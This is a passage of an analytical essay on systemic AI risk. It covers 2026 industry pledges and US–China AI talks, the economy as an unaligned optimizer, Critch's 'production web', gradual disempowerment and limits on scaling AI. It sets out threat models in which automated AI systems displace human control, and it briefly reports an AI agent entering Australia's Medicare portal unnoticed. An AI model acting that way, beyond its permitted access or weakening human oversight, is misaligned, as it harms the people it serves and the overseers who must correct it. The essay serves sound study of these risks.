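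Schmachtenberger partly agrees, since he thinks that people gain little by lying in a small group and that multipolar traps became more common when societies outgrew such groups. There are fewer frontier AI companies than fishermen in Alanya. But the companies cannot see into one another's data centres, so they would need inspectors for the monitoring that the fishermen can do by sight.

### The pledges of 2026

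On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

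The commitments fit the pattern of a multipolar trap. Admitting evaluators puts a company at little disadvantage even if its rivals refuse, so Anthropic could do it alone. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind, and neither company promised to do that. The evaluators could still make a later agreement easier to keep, because they might notice a forbidden training run within days. But rivals can respond only to cheating they learn about, and evaluators who found it could not prove it to anyone else if they were bound by redactions like those in METR's report on Anthropic.

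On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

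The United States and China also began to cooperate. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported in September that the two presidents had agreed on a way to communicate about AI dangers. The White House said both sides would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

| Agreement | What participants promise | Who checks | Penalty for breaking it |
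|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | To admit outside evaluators | The evaluators | Loss of reputation |
| White House accord | Controls, audits and a board committee | The auditors | Loss of reputation |
| US–China dialogue | To talk, and to warn of serious incidents | Each government | None announced |
| Montreal Protocol, for comparison | To phase out listed chemicals | Governments and atmospheric scientists | Suspension of treaty rights |

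None of the AI agreements so far limits how fast a company or country may develop AI, though they strengthen the monitoring that such a limit would need.

### November's talks and chip rules

The dialogue with China went ahead in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

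The channel's value depends on which incidents get reported and how quickly. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal, so even a hotline that connects within minutes could have carried the news almost two months late.

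The channel is also more useful for handling accidents than for detecting cheating. Both governments gain if a warning keeps one from mistaking an accidental cyberattack for a deliberate one, but a government secretly breaking a limit on AI development would have no reason to report itself.

Meanwhile the race continued. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Shipments to five countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil, now need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. The rules took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen.

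At that meeting, Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said the technology must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In its account of the talks, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

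The results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, former White House official Chris McGuire said in a panel discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, according to VOA. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both therefore see something to win by racing, as do the players in the game. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

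### Is there a single root cause?

Schmachtenberger gives many examples of his root cause, the pursuit of narrow goals, but doesn't show that it is the only cause or the most important one. Almost everything people do on purpose has a narrow goal, including successes such as the campaign against smallpox and the Montreal Protocol. A cause present in both successes and disasters can't explain the difference between them. Rivalry is a more specific cause, but some risks would exist without it. An AI developer with no competitors could still misjudge what its model would do.

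A defender can reply that the thesis concerns the combination of narrow goals, rivalry and great power, and that rivalry makes mistakes more likely because it leaves less time for testing. That is plausible, and researchers could check it by comparing how long developers test their models with and without a competitor close behind. But rivalry would then be one contributor among several.

The thesis is also hard to refute. Its proponents can say that a treaty that prevents a disaster has only bought time, and they can blame any disaster that does happen on the underlying causes. To be testable, the thesis would have to predict something we wouldn't expect if the risks were unrelated, for example that solving one problem regularly creates another of the same kind. The ozone treaty did create another problem, because many of the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were powerful greenhouse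 gases. But governments dealt with that problem by amending the same treaty in 2016 to cut those gases too, without redesigning civilization.

The claim that solving one risk gains only a little time depends on how large that risk is relative to the others. Suppose there are ten independent risks of 1 per cent a year each. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 9.6 per cent, and removing one risk lowers it only to 8.6 per cent. If instead one risk is 5 per cent a year and the other nine are 0.5 per cent each, the combined chance is about the same, at 9.2 per cent, but removing the largest risk lowers it to 4.4 per cent.

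Toby Ord's estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice* are closer to the second case. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6. He put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. If these risks are independent, eliminating the risk from AI would lower the total from about 17 per cent to about 7 per cent. Ord's figures are personal judgements, but anyone who roughly shares them has good reason to work on AI directly.

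The practical worry about the metacrisis thesis is that people who believe only a new civilization will help may neglect laboratory security, incident reporting or vaccines, where a few years' work can achieve definite results. Schmachtenberger would answer that narrow solutions can backfire, as when AI that helps to cure cancer also makes biological weapons easier to build. He doesn't reject work on single risks, and even on his view the time it gains is valuable, because new institutions take decades to build. Some of that work also helps to build them. Inspectors who learn to verify a limit on AI training would reduce one risk and give rivals practice in keeping an agreement that neither can enforce alone.

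## The growth economy as a superorganism and an unaligned optimizer

Hagens and Schmachtenberger disagree about whether growth or rivalry comes first, but both describe a world economy that nobody controls. Several writers go further and compare it to a badly designed AI. They see it as an *unaligned optimizer*, a process that is good at pushing the world towards a goal other than what people value. If they are right, an AI model that does exactly what its owner asks could still do harm by speeding the economy towards that goal.

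### Hagens's superorganism

*Economics for the future* (Hagens, 2020) describes the global economy as working like a flock of starlings, which flies as one although no bird leads it. Each bird copies its neighbours, avoids getting too close and flies towards the centre. In the economy, people work with others to earn a financial surplus, behave as their culture expects, and spend the surplus on comfort and enjoyment. Most comforts take energy, so together they create a growing demand for energy that no one planned. Hagens calls the result a *superorganism*, a word biologists use for ant colonies.

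Hagens thinks economists underrate energy because it is so cheap. A barrel of oil can do about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of work, and a labourer can do about 0.6 in a day, so one barrel equals more than 11 years of labour. Hagens lowers this to 4.5 years because people turn energy into useful work more efficiently. On that basis, the fossil fuels the world burns in a year do the work of about 500 billion people, while the real workforce is about four billion. The comparison covers only physical work and leaves out mental work such as designing engines. Hagens also rejects the theory that energy alone creates economic value.

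Hagens treats money as a claim on energy, because producing anything that money can buy takes energy. (He acknowledges in a footnote that this is a simplification, since money is also a claim on materials and much else.) Debt is then a claim on future energy. An oil company that borrows can drill expensive wells now instead of later, which raises production for a while but makes the later decline steeper. Hagens thinks whole economies do the same.

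He also argues that debt makes growth necessary. Commercial banks create money when they lend, but they don't create the extra money that borrowers will owe as interest, so the economy has to keep growing for borrowers to be able to pay.

Hagens says nobody steers this system, including billionaires, politicians or a secret cabal. In the 1930s economists chose gross domestic product (GDP) as a measure of economic activity, and governments later made it a goal. Hagens says a superorganism could in principle be superintelligent, but he compares ours to a brainless amoeba that moves towards food.

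### Hagens's reply to Amodei

In an essay published in early 2026, Dario Amodei compared powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. Hagens replied that February in The Great Simplification. He found Amodei's list of dangers useful but thought a more basic question was missing from the debate about AI: "what are we actually optimizing for?" If the answer is still growth, power and advantage, he argued, better optimization will only bring the same bad outcome sooner.

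Hagens therefore worries less about the alignment of individual models than about the courts, regulators, company boards and security agencies that decide who may deploy AI and what happens when it fails. He believes most harm in modern life comes from bad incentives and from organisations that leave others to bear the consequences of their actions, not from a lack of intelligence.

He speculates, and labels it as speculation, that debt keeps governments from slowing down. Countries that can't otherwise repay what they owe may be counting on AI to produce enough growth to keep them solvent. If so, the pressure to grow that Hagens described in 2020 has become a reason to build AI.

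In the same essay, Hagens quotes Dennis Meadows, of *The Limits to Growth*, as saying that tools don't change goals but "just amplify the priorities of whoever holds the tool". Meadows was probably talking about technology in general. The remark probably comes from The Great Simplification's *Limits to Growth turns 50*, an interview that Metacast's *Limits to Growth turns 50* (2022) dates to 30 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The show notes list oil, soil and the ozone layer but not AI.

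Schmachtenberger would agree with only half of the remark, because he thinks tools also change their users' values. If he is right, people with good priorities may not keep them once they use AI.

### From slow AI to an autonomous superintelligence

The comparison between companies and AI is older than today's AI models. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) thought the risk of robots taking over was very small, but wrote that people already shared the planet with corporations, which he considered artificial intelligent agents. In December 2017 two science-fiction writers made similar arguments. One of them, Charlie Stross, called companies slow AIs at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, and compared their pursuit of profit to the paperclip maximizer's pursuit of paperclips.

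In an essay for BuzzFeed News, Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that learns to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this was a good description of a technology company that pursues growth at any cost. He suggested that executives feared such an AI because they imagined it behaving like their own firms. He wrote that both lack insight, the ability to step back and notice that a goal has become absurd.

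In the conversation with Hagens, Schmachtenberger makes the claim about the whole world. He says that corporations and states together are "already a general autonomous super intelligence", which runs on human brains with help from computers. In his account, markets reward some people for finding new ways to make money and others for exploiting those discoveries, so the system both searches and optimizes, as an AI does in training. He concludes that nobody can safely build increasingly general AI inside this system, because any company or country that builds it will have goals narrower than the good of all life.

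The argument has four premises:

1. The economy pursues a goal effectively.
2. That goal differs from human welfare.
3. The economy resists attempts to correct it.
4. AI gives it more power.

If all four hold, aligning each AI model with its owner's wishes is not enough.

### Does the economy have one goal?

Most companies pursue profit, households want comfort and security, and politicians want votes. These goals can conflict with growth. A monopoly, for example, can raise its profits by producing less and charging more. Schmachtenberger himself says the system serves a collection of narrow goals, with growth as a by-product.

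People have also repeatedly given up growth for something else, which an economy that simply maximized output would not do. In Germany, the average worker's annual hours fell from more than 3,000 in 1870 to under 1,400 today. In 2020, governments closed shops and factories to slow the spread of COVID-19, and world output fell by about 3 per cent.

A defender can reply that output per person still grew enormously over those 150 years, and that governments tried to restart growth as soon as they could in 2020. Both points are true, but they show a strong tendency, not a single objective. An optimizer with an objective can accept a loss now for a larger gain later, whereas Hagens says his superorganism can't plan at all. It may do great damage, as a flooding river can, but it can't anticipate a dam and find a way round it. Individual companies can anticipate obstacles, for example by lobbying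 against a law before a parliament votes on it.

### Does growth differ from welfare?

Schmachtenberger says markets would serve people well if buyers wanted only what improves their lives and chose rationally, because sellers would then compete to improve lives. In reality, sellers also profit from addiction and manufactured desires, and leave others to bear the harm from their pollution.

Hagens points out that Americans use about 20 times as much energy per person as Filipinos, but the same share of people in both countries call themselves very happy. One pair of countries is weak evidence, and surveys that cover most of the world find that people in richer countries rate their lives more highly. Each doubling of income goes with a roughly equal rise in these ratings. Doubling an income of $1,000 a year takes an extra $1,000, while doubling an income of $50,000 takes an extra $50,000.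 The same dollar increase in income per person therefore goes with a much larger rise in welfare in poor countries than in rich ones, where most AI companies are.

### Prices, laws and votes

Societies have several ways to correct an economy. In 1978, 50.5 per cent of Austrian voters opposed starting up a finished nuclear power station, and it never opened. In the United States, emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 78 per cent between 1970 and 2020 under the Clean Air Act, while the economy grew nearly fourfold. Power plants and factories in the European Union's carbon market have to pay for their emissions, which fell by about 47 per cent between 2005 and 2023. Subsidies for wind and solar power contributed to that fall. Some factories may also have moved abroad, which Hagens argues has happened in rich countries generally.

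These cases show that people can correct the economy, though with uneven success. Correction worked best where one government had authority over the polluters and the polluters could afford a substitute. Neither condition fully holds for global carbon dioxide emissions, which reached a record in 2018 after decades of agreements, and AI resembles them in both respects.

AI could help companies find gaps in a law, but it could also help regulators find the companies that exploit them. So the argument needs more than the premise that AI gives the economy more power. AI also has to help companies and markets more than it helps the people who try to correct them. This is plausible because companies have more money and can adopt new tools faster, but nobody has measured it.

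### Does debt force growth?

Hagens treats a flow as if it were a stock in his claim about interest. Suppose firms owe banks $1,000 at 5 per cent and so pay $50 a year. The banks pay out the $50 as wages, dividends and interest to savers. If the recipients spend it all on the firms' goods, the firms have $50 again for next year's interest. Firms can therefore pay interest every year with the same money, without any growth in output or debt.

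The result changes if banks and savers keep a share h of the interest. Firms lose that money, and somebody has to borrow the same amount to keep spending level. With an interest rate i, debt then grows at a rate of h × i a year. In the example, if banks and savers keep a fifth, debt has to grow by $10, or 1 per cent. Unless output grows as fast, debt becomes an ever larger burden. In 2009 the economist Mathias Binswanger made a similar argument, finding that a capitalist economy needs some growth because banks retain part of their profits.

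In *Does credit create a 'growth imperative'?* (2015), Tim Jackson and Peter Victor tested the claim that interest makes growth unavoidable, using a system dynamics model of an economy in which banks create money and charge interest. They found that neither practice by itself makes growth necessary. The model economy could move from growth to a steady state without crashing, and government spending that rose in bad times helped to stabilize it. The model can show only that a steady state is possible under its assumptions, one of which is that households don't keep adding to their savings, but that is enough to refute the claim.

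Ending growth is harder in an economy that already has large debts. Suppose a government owes as much as the country produces in a year, pays 3 per cent interest and borrows only to cover the interest. If the economy also grows by 3 per cent a year, the debt stays at 100 per cent of output. If growth stops, the debt reaches 181 per cent of output after 20 years. The government could raise taxes, allow inflation or default, but growth is the least painful way out. Hagens's guess about why governments want AI therefore doesn't depend on his theory of interest.

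Rising productivity also creates pressure to grow. If workers produce 2 per cent more per hour each year and output stays the same, the economy needs 18 per cent fewer hours of work after ten years. Unless people share the remaining work, some lose their jobs, so governments prefer growth. If AI raised productivity by 10 per cent a year, the economy would need 61 per cent fewer hours after ten years. In *Growth imperatives* (2019), Oliver Richters and Andreas Siemoneit trace the pressure mainly to technology, which firms have to keep investing in because their competitors do. If they are right, reforming money and banking would not remove the pressure, and better AI would increase it.

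### Why a company is not a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky has rejected the comparison between companies and superintelligent AI. His reply on Arbital, *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, distinguishes tasks that many people can share from tasks that need one very good mind. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played Go against the world champion in 2010, it could have done little better than put forward its best player, and would have lost. In 1999, Garry Kasparov beat a team of chess players from around the world who chose their moves by vote. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are often worse at it than their smartest employee.

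Companies also think no faster than the people in them, and can't redesign those people's brains. An AI might be able to run much faster, improve its own algorithms and make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. Companies also face limits on how they pursue their goals. An executive who had a rival murdered would face prison, while most of the profit would go to other people. Even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to an order that would kill everyone, including them.

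AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* reaches a similar conclusion using Nick Bostrom's categories, which distinguish superintelligence by speed, quality of thought and the number of minds working together. Companies come closest to the last kind, but Bostrom reserves the term for groups far more capable than any that exist.

The comparison is also easy to misuse. The video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* notes that people who accept it tend to split along political lines, with some concluding that society should control companies much more tightly or even abolish them. Arbital rejects the inferences that superintelligent AI can't be worse than companies, and that companies are the real danger and AI a distraction.

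Yudkowsky's objection to treating companies as superintelligences is convincing about companies as they are now, but it also gives a reason to worry about automating them. Its most reassuring point depends on companies being staffed by people, who help restrain them by refusing orders, leaking documents or being lazy. As a company replaces its staff with AI, it loses those restraints and gains the speed and copying that Yudkowsky lists as advantages of AI.

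### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described such a future in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, software companies sell AI assistants that help managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all their work, and companies that let it do so make deals faster than the rest. Highly automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, energy and manufacturing. Critch calls this network the *production web*.

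People find it increasingly hard to tell whether the web of companies still serves them. The companies are profitable and productive, so few owners want to interfere. Eventually the web uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

No single AI system or company has to intend this. Critch calls the production web a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning the outcome stays much the same whoever takes part. A company that keeps its human managers loses customers to one that automates. Critch's account is more exact than Hagens's because it specifies the participants, what each gains by automating, and the point at which people lose track of what is happening.

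Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected in the comments on the essay that shareholders don't want to suffocate, so well-aligned AI systems would warn them and help to prevent it. If so, Critch's story depends on a failure to align individual systems after all.

The answer depends on what a shareholder could do with the warning. An honest assistant might say that the web is dangerous, and that one company's withdrawal would cost its owners money without stopping the web. Good advice alone doesn't remove this multipolar trap. But assistants that owners trust could also help them negotiate an agreement and check that others keep it, so better alignment would improve the chances of escaping the trap.

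### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why institutions might stop serving people even if no AI system disobeyed. People influence institutions deliberately, through votes, strikes and what they choose to buy, and also without trying, because economies, states and cultures can't function without human work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the second kind of influence because they have never seen it missing.

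A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. If AI does the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies have less reason to produce what everyone else wants.

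States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In August 1991 Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed within days. A state with automated forces might not face such a refusal.

A government's need for taxes affects its incentives. Suppose a state collects 100 a year in taxes, 60 of it from people's work. Closing some schools would save 2 a year but eventually reduce people's earnings, and with them the taxes on work, by 10 per cent. The government would lose 6 to save 2, so even a selfish ruler would keep the schools open. If AI profits supplied most of the revenue and work only 10, the government would lose 1 to save 2, and the same ruler would gain by closing the schools without having become any greedier or crueler. The schools stop paying for themselves once work supplies less than 20.

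Cultures have depended on people too. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems could spread and preserve by themselves would not have this limit. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney as an early and mostly harmless case. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could easily imitate it.

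Several reinforcing loops drive the change. Companies that keep close human supervision lose to faster rivals, and countries face the same pressure. Students who expect AI to take over a profession don't train for it, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes AI more necessary. Companies that make money from AI can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in its favour, as tobacco companies did for decades.

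Wages could mislead workers about the danger from AI, because pay could keep rising until shortly before it collapses. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. While some tasks still need people, AI makes everything else cheaper and the remaining human work more valuable. Once few such tasks are left, there are more than enough people to do them, so wages fall.

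Attempts to help can also weaken people's position. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers, but the state no longer depends on them. System dynamics calls this trap *shifting the burden*, in which a remedy relieves a symptom but erodes the ability to solve the underlying problem.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can't reliably obtain food, land or energy, because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, and that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent it.

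| | Superorganism | Production web | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Pursuit of surplus, cheap energy and debt | Competition between automated companies | Competition to replace people with AI |
| Needs AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Why people lack control | Nobody was ever in charge | Machines trade faster than people can follow | Institutions no longer need people |
| Worst outcome | Economic contraction and ecological damage | Loss of what people need to live | Permanent powerlessness or extinction |

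Gradual disempowerment is the strongest of the three arguments that aligning individual models is not enough. It assumes that institutions would serve people much less if they needed people less. It doesn't assume that the economy has a single goal, that debt forces growth, or that companies are superintelligent.

### Do institutions serve only the people they need?

The best evidence comes from *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as examples of governments that can ignore their people. Research on whether oil makes countries less democratic is divided. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), found that it does. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed individual countries over long periods and found no general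 effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of income, but it is only a partial test because Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the police and army. Full automation would end all three at once, which no country has experienced.

Retired people do little paid work, but in most democracies they have pensions, health care and a great deal of political influence. Their votes protect them, which shows that deliberate influence can work for people who are not economically useful. But they live among working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, so their position may be less secure in a society where hardly anyone works.

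Ownership could also protect people. If everyone owned shares in AI companies, they would still have money to spend and votes at shareholders' meetings. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live on capital or public payments, but doubt that they could supervise decisions too fast and complex for them to understand. Christiano's point about honest assistants is relevant here, because a citizen with a trustworthy AI adviser might understand a budget better than most voters do now. Whether this helps depends on people getting such advice while they can still act on it.

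*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, both of which assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is open to doubt because AI companies depend on chip factories, power grids and paying customers, and a society whose members could no longer afford basic goods might not sustain these. Unrest or a fall in demand could act as a balancing loop. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people may stay prosperous until very late, and that automated companies might by then buy mostly from one another.

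Later work has mostly described the process in more detail instead of testing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one version as a flowchart in which widespread use of AI displaces workers until they can't afford what they need to survive. It suggests managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. That would prevent absolute disempowerment, but state payments alone would not restore people's influence.

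*Who's in Charge?* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. It found a severe risk in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users rated conversations more favourably when the risk was greater, so a developer that trained its models to please users might make the problem worse. The study concerns people's own judgement and does not show whether institutions need people less.

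Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would show how far institutions rely on AI, but not whether they still serve people. Researchers could test whether governments still do by comparing them as their revenue shifts from taxes on wages to taxes on AI profits. If the theory is right, governments with the largest shift should spend less on schools and health care than similar governments, even when they can afford to spend more, or they should restrict protest more.

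## Physical and financial limits on AI scaling

Arguments about AI overshoot usually treat people's ability to control AI as the limit. But AI also needs electricity, chips, data and money. If the computing used for training grows fivefold a year, it will eventually need more of these than anyone can supply. If growth reaches such a limit early enough, AI may never become too powerful to control.

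### Ceilings, rising costs and queues

Some obstacles to growth are *hard ceilings*, which stop it no matter how much anyone pays. Others are *rising costs*, which stop it only when buyers refuse to pay more, or *queues*, which delay it until new supply arrives.

The time signals take to travel between chips is the closest thing to a hard limit on AI scaling. A model learns from batches of data in sequence, and the signals delay each batch, so a run that must finish within months can process only a limited number of batches. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that this delay would cap training runs at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² operations. If runs grew fivefold a year from their 2025 level, they would reach this limit between about 2030 and 2033. The limit could change if engineers connected the chips differently.

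Most of the shortages in the news are waits for supply. A long wait can severely hold back AI, because at fivefold growth a year, training compute would otherwise increase about 3,000-fold in five years.

### Electricity and the grid

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) projects that they will use 950 in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world total.

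A year earlier, the IEA had projected almost the same data centre electricity demand for 2030, at 945 terawatt-hours (The Star, *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, 2025). Investment plans grew enormously in between, but the IEA thinks supply chain shortages have made faster growth before 2030 less likely, as would be expected if projects had to queue for supplies.

The world can generate another 3 per cent more electricity, but not always where and when developers want it. Companies can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In the United States, a transmission line takes about ten years, and new power plants recently waited five years on average for a grid connection.

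Some developers avoid the wait by building gas power stations on site but, as in World3, removing one obstacle leads to the next. They must compete for turbines, for which worldwide orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. To keep the supply reliable, they also need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of these projects in the United States have begun clearing land or building.

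Data centres need power around the clock, but Hagens also notes that the US generating capacity operators can turn on at will has shrunk for almost 20 years, while wind and solar have grown. He expects higher prices and a more fragile grid. Batteries could help, and the IEA thinks data centres may install 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

The cost of power alone is unlikely to stop the growth. Epoch AI estimated that building and running gas plants for AI chips would add about 20 per cent to the cost of the chips, or 40 per cent by 2030. Developers can afford that, but they can't get a new transmission line built by next year just by paying more.

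### Chips, memory and copper

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. One bottleneck is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

Training compute has grown about twice as fast as chip sales, which is possible only while the leading developers take a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of all AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they started with a quarter of the world's stock and quadrupled their compute every year, they would need all of it in just under five years with the stock tripling annually, as it did in 2025, or in three years with the stock growing only 2.5-fold.

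Copper is a smaller problem. A Microsoft data centre near Chicago used about 27 tonnes per megawatt, according to the American copper industry's trade association. At that rate, 20 gigawatts of new data centres a year would need 540,000 tonnes, a little over 2 per cent of 2024 world mine production. Data centres could outbid many other users for it, so copper is a rising cost. The supply of some minerals for advanced power electronics is more vulnerable, because they come from a few producers, notably in China, and governments have begun to restrict the trade.

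### Training data

Language models learn from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In 2024 the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion, or roughly 30 times as many. Developers usually enlarge the model in step with the data, so they could use 30 times the data to train a model 30 times as large, which would take about 900 times the compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, developers would use up the web's text in about five years.

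Epoch AI thought images and video might roughly double the supply of training data. Models can also generate training data, especially in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Epoch AI roughly estimated that generating a whole dataset would take about as much compute as training the model on it. Running out of human text would then double the compute needed, which would delay developers by about five months if compute grows fivefold a year. The estimate is speculative because nobody had shown that the method works for the whole training of a leading model.

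### Capital

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

Some large technology companies now spend more than they earn. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after running costs and investment. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. They increasingly borrow to cover the difference. Together with Microsoft and Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that large cloud companies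 could invest up to $1.163 trillion in 2027.

Suppose the $730 billion of buildings and equipment bought in one year lasts five years on average and investors want a return of 10 per cent. To justify that year's investment alone, the companies would need about $193 billion a year in revenue after running costs, or $119 billion a year if the buildings and equipment last ten years.

Anthropic's revenue from April to June was $11.6 billion, or $46 billion at an annual rate, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Only part of that reaches the companies that own the data centres, but those companies have other customers and use some of the equipment for their own products.

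Revenue is growing very fast too. Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, and its compute costs fell from 201 to 55 per cent of revenue. In August an Epoch AI case study of the company concluded that a lack of money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

If the four companies' investment kept growing by 75 per cent a year, it would reach about $6.8 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of what all the world's workers earn. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. It adds that repeating this decade's increase in compute would otherwise take until about 2050.

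### A projection to 2030

A simple calculation shows how soon electricity would limit training if compute kept growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Meta published better figures on power for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released a year earlier. Its training took 4 × 10²⁵ operations over 72 days, on chips that needed 27 megawatts. Grok 4 took 12.5 times as many operations. If chips had become 1.28 times as efficient in the meantime, their average yearly gain from 2010 to 2024, a run of the same length would have needed 27 × 12.5 / 1.28, or about 264 megawatts. After t more years, the largest run would need

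P(t) = 0.264 × (5 / 1.28)^t gigawatts.

American power stations produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023.

| Year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power for the largest run (GW) | 0.26 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 16 | 61 | 240 |
| Share of US generation in 2023 | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 13% | 50% |

A single training run would pass 10 per cent of US generation in 2029 and need half of it in 2030.

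Developers could reduce the power by using less precise calculations, which roughly halves it, and by spreading a run over 270 days instead of 72. Together these steps would cut the power by a factor of 7.5, to about 32 gigawatts in 2030. It would still pass 10 per cent later that year, so this large one-off saving would delay that point by only about a year and a half. Developers can't repeat the saving by making runs ever longer. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that leading developers will reach that length around 2027.

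The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If compute grows fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the largest run in 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts after the same savings. That is within the 4 to 16 gigawatts that Epoch AI forecast with EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry. The present trend therefore can't last much beyond 2029, but slightly slower growth could continue longer.

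### How Epoch AI's 2024 forecast has held up

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow in 2030.

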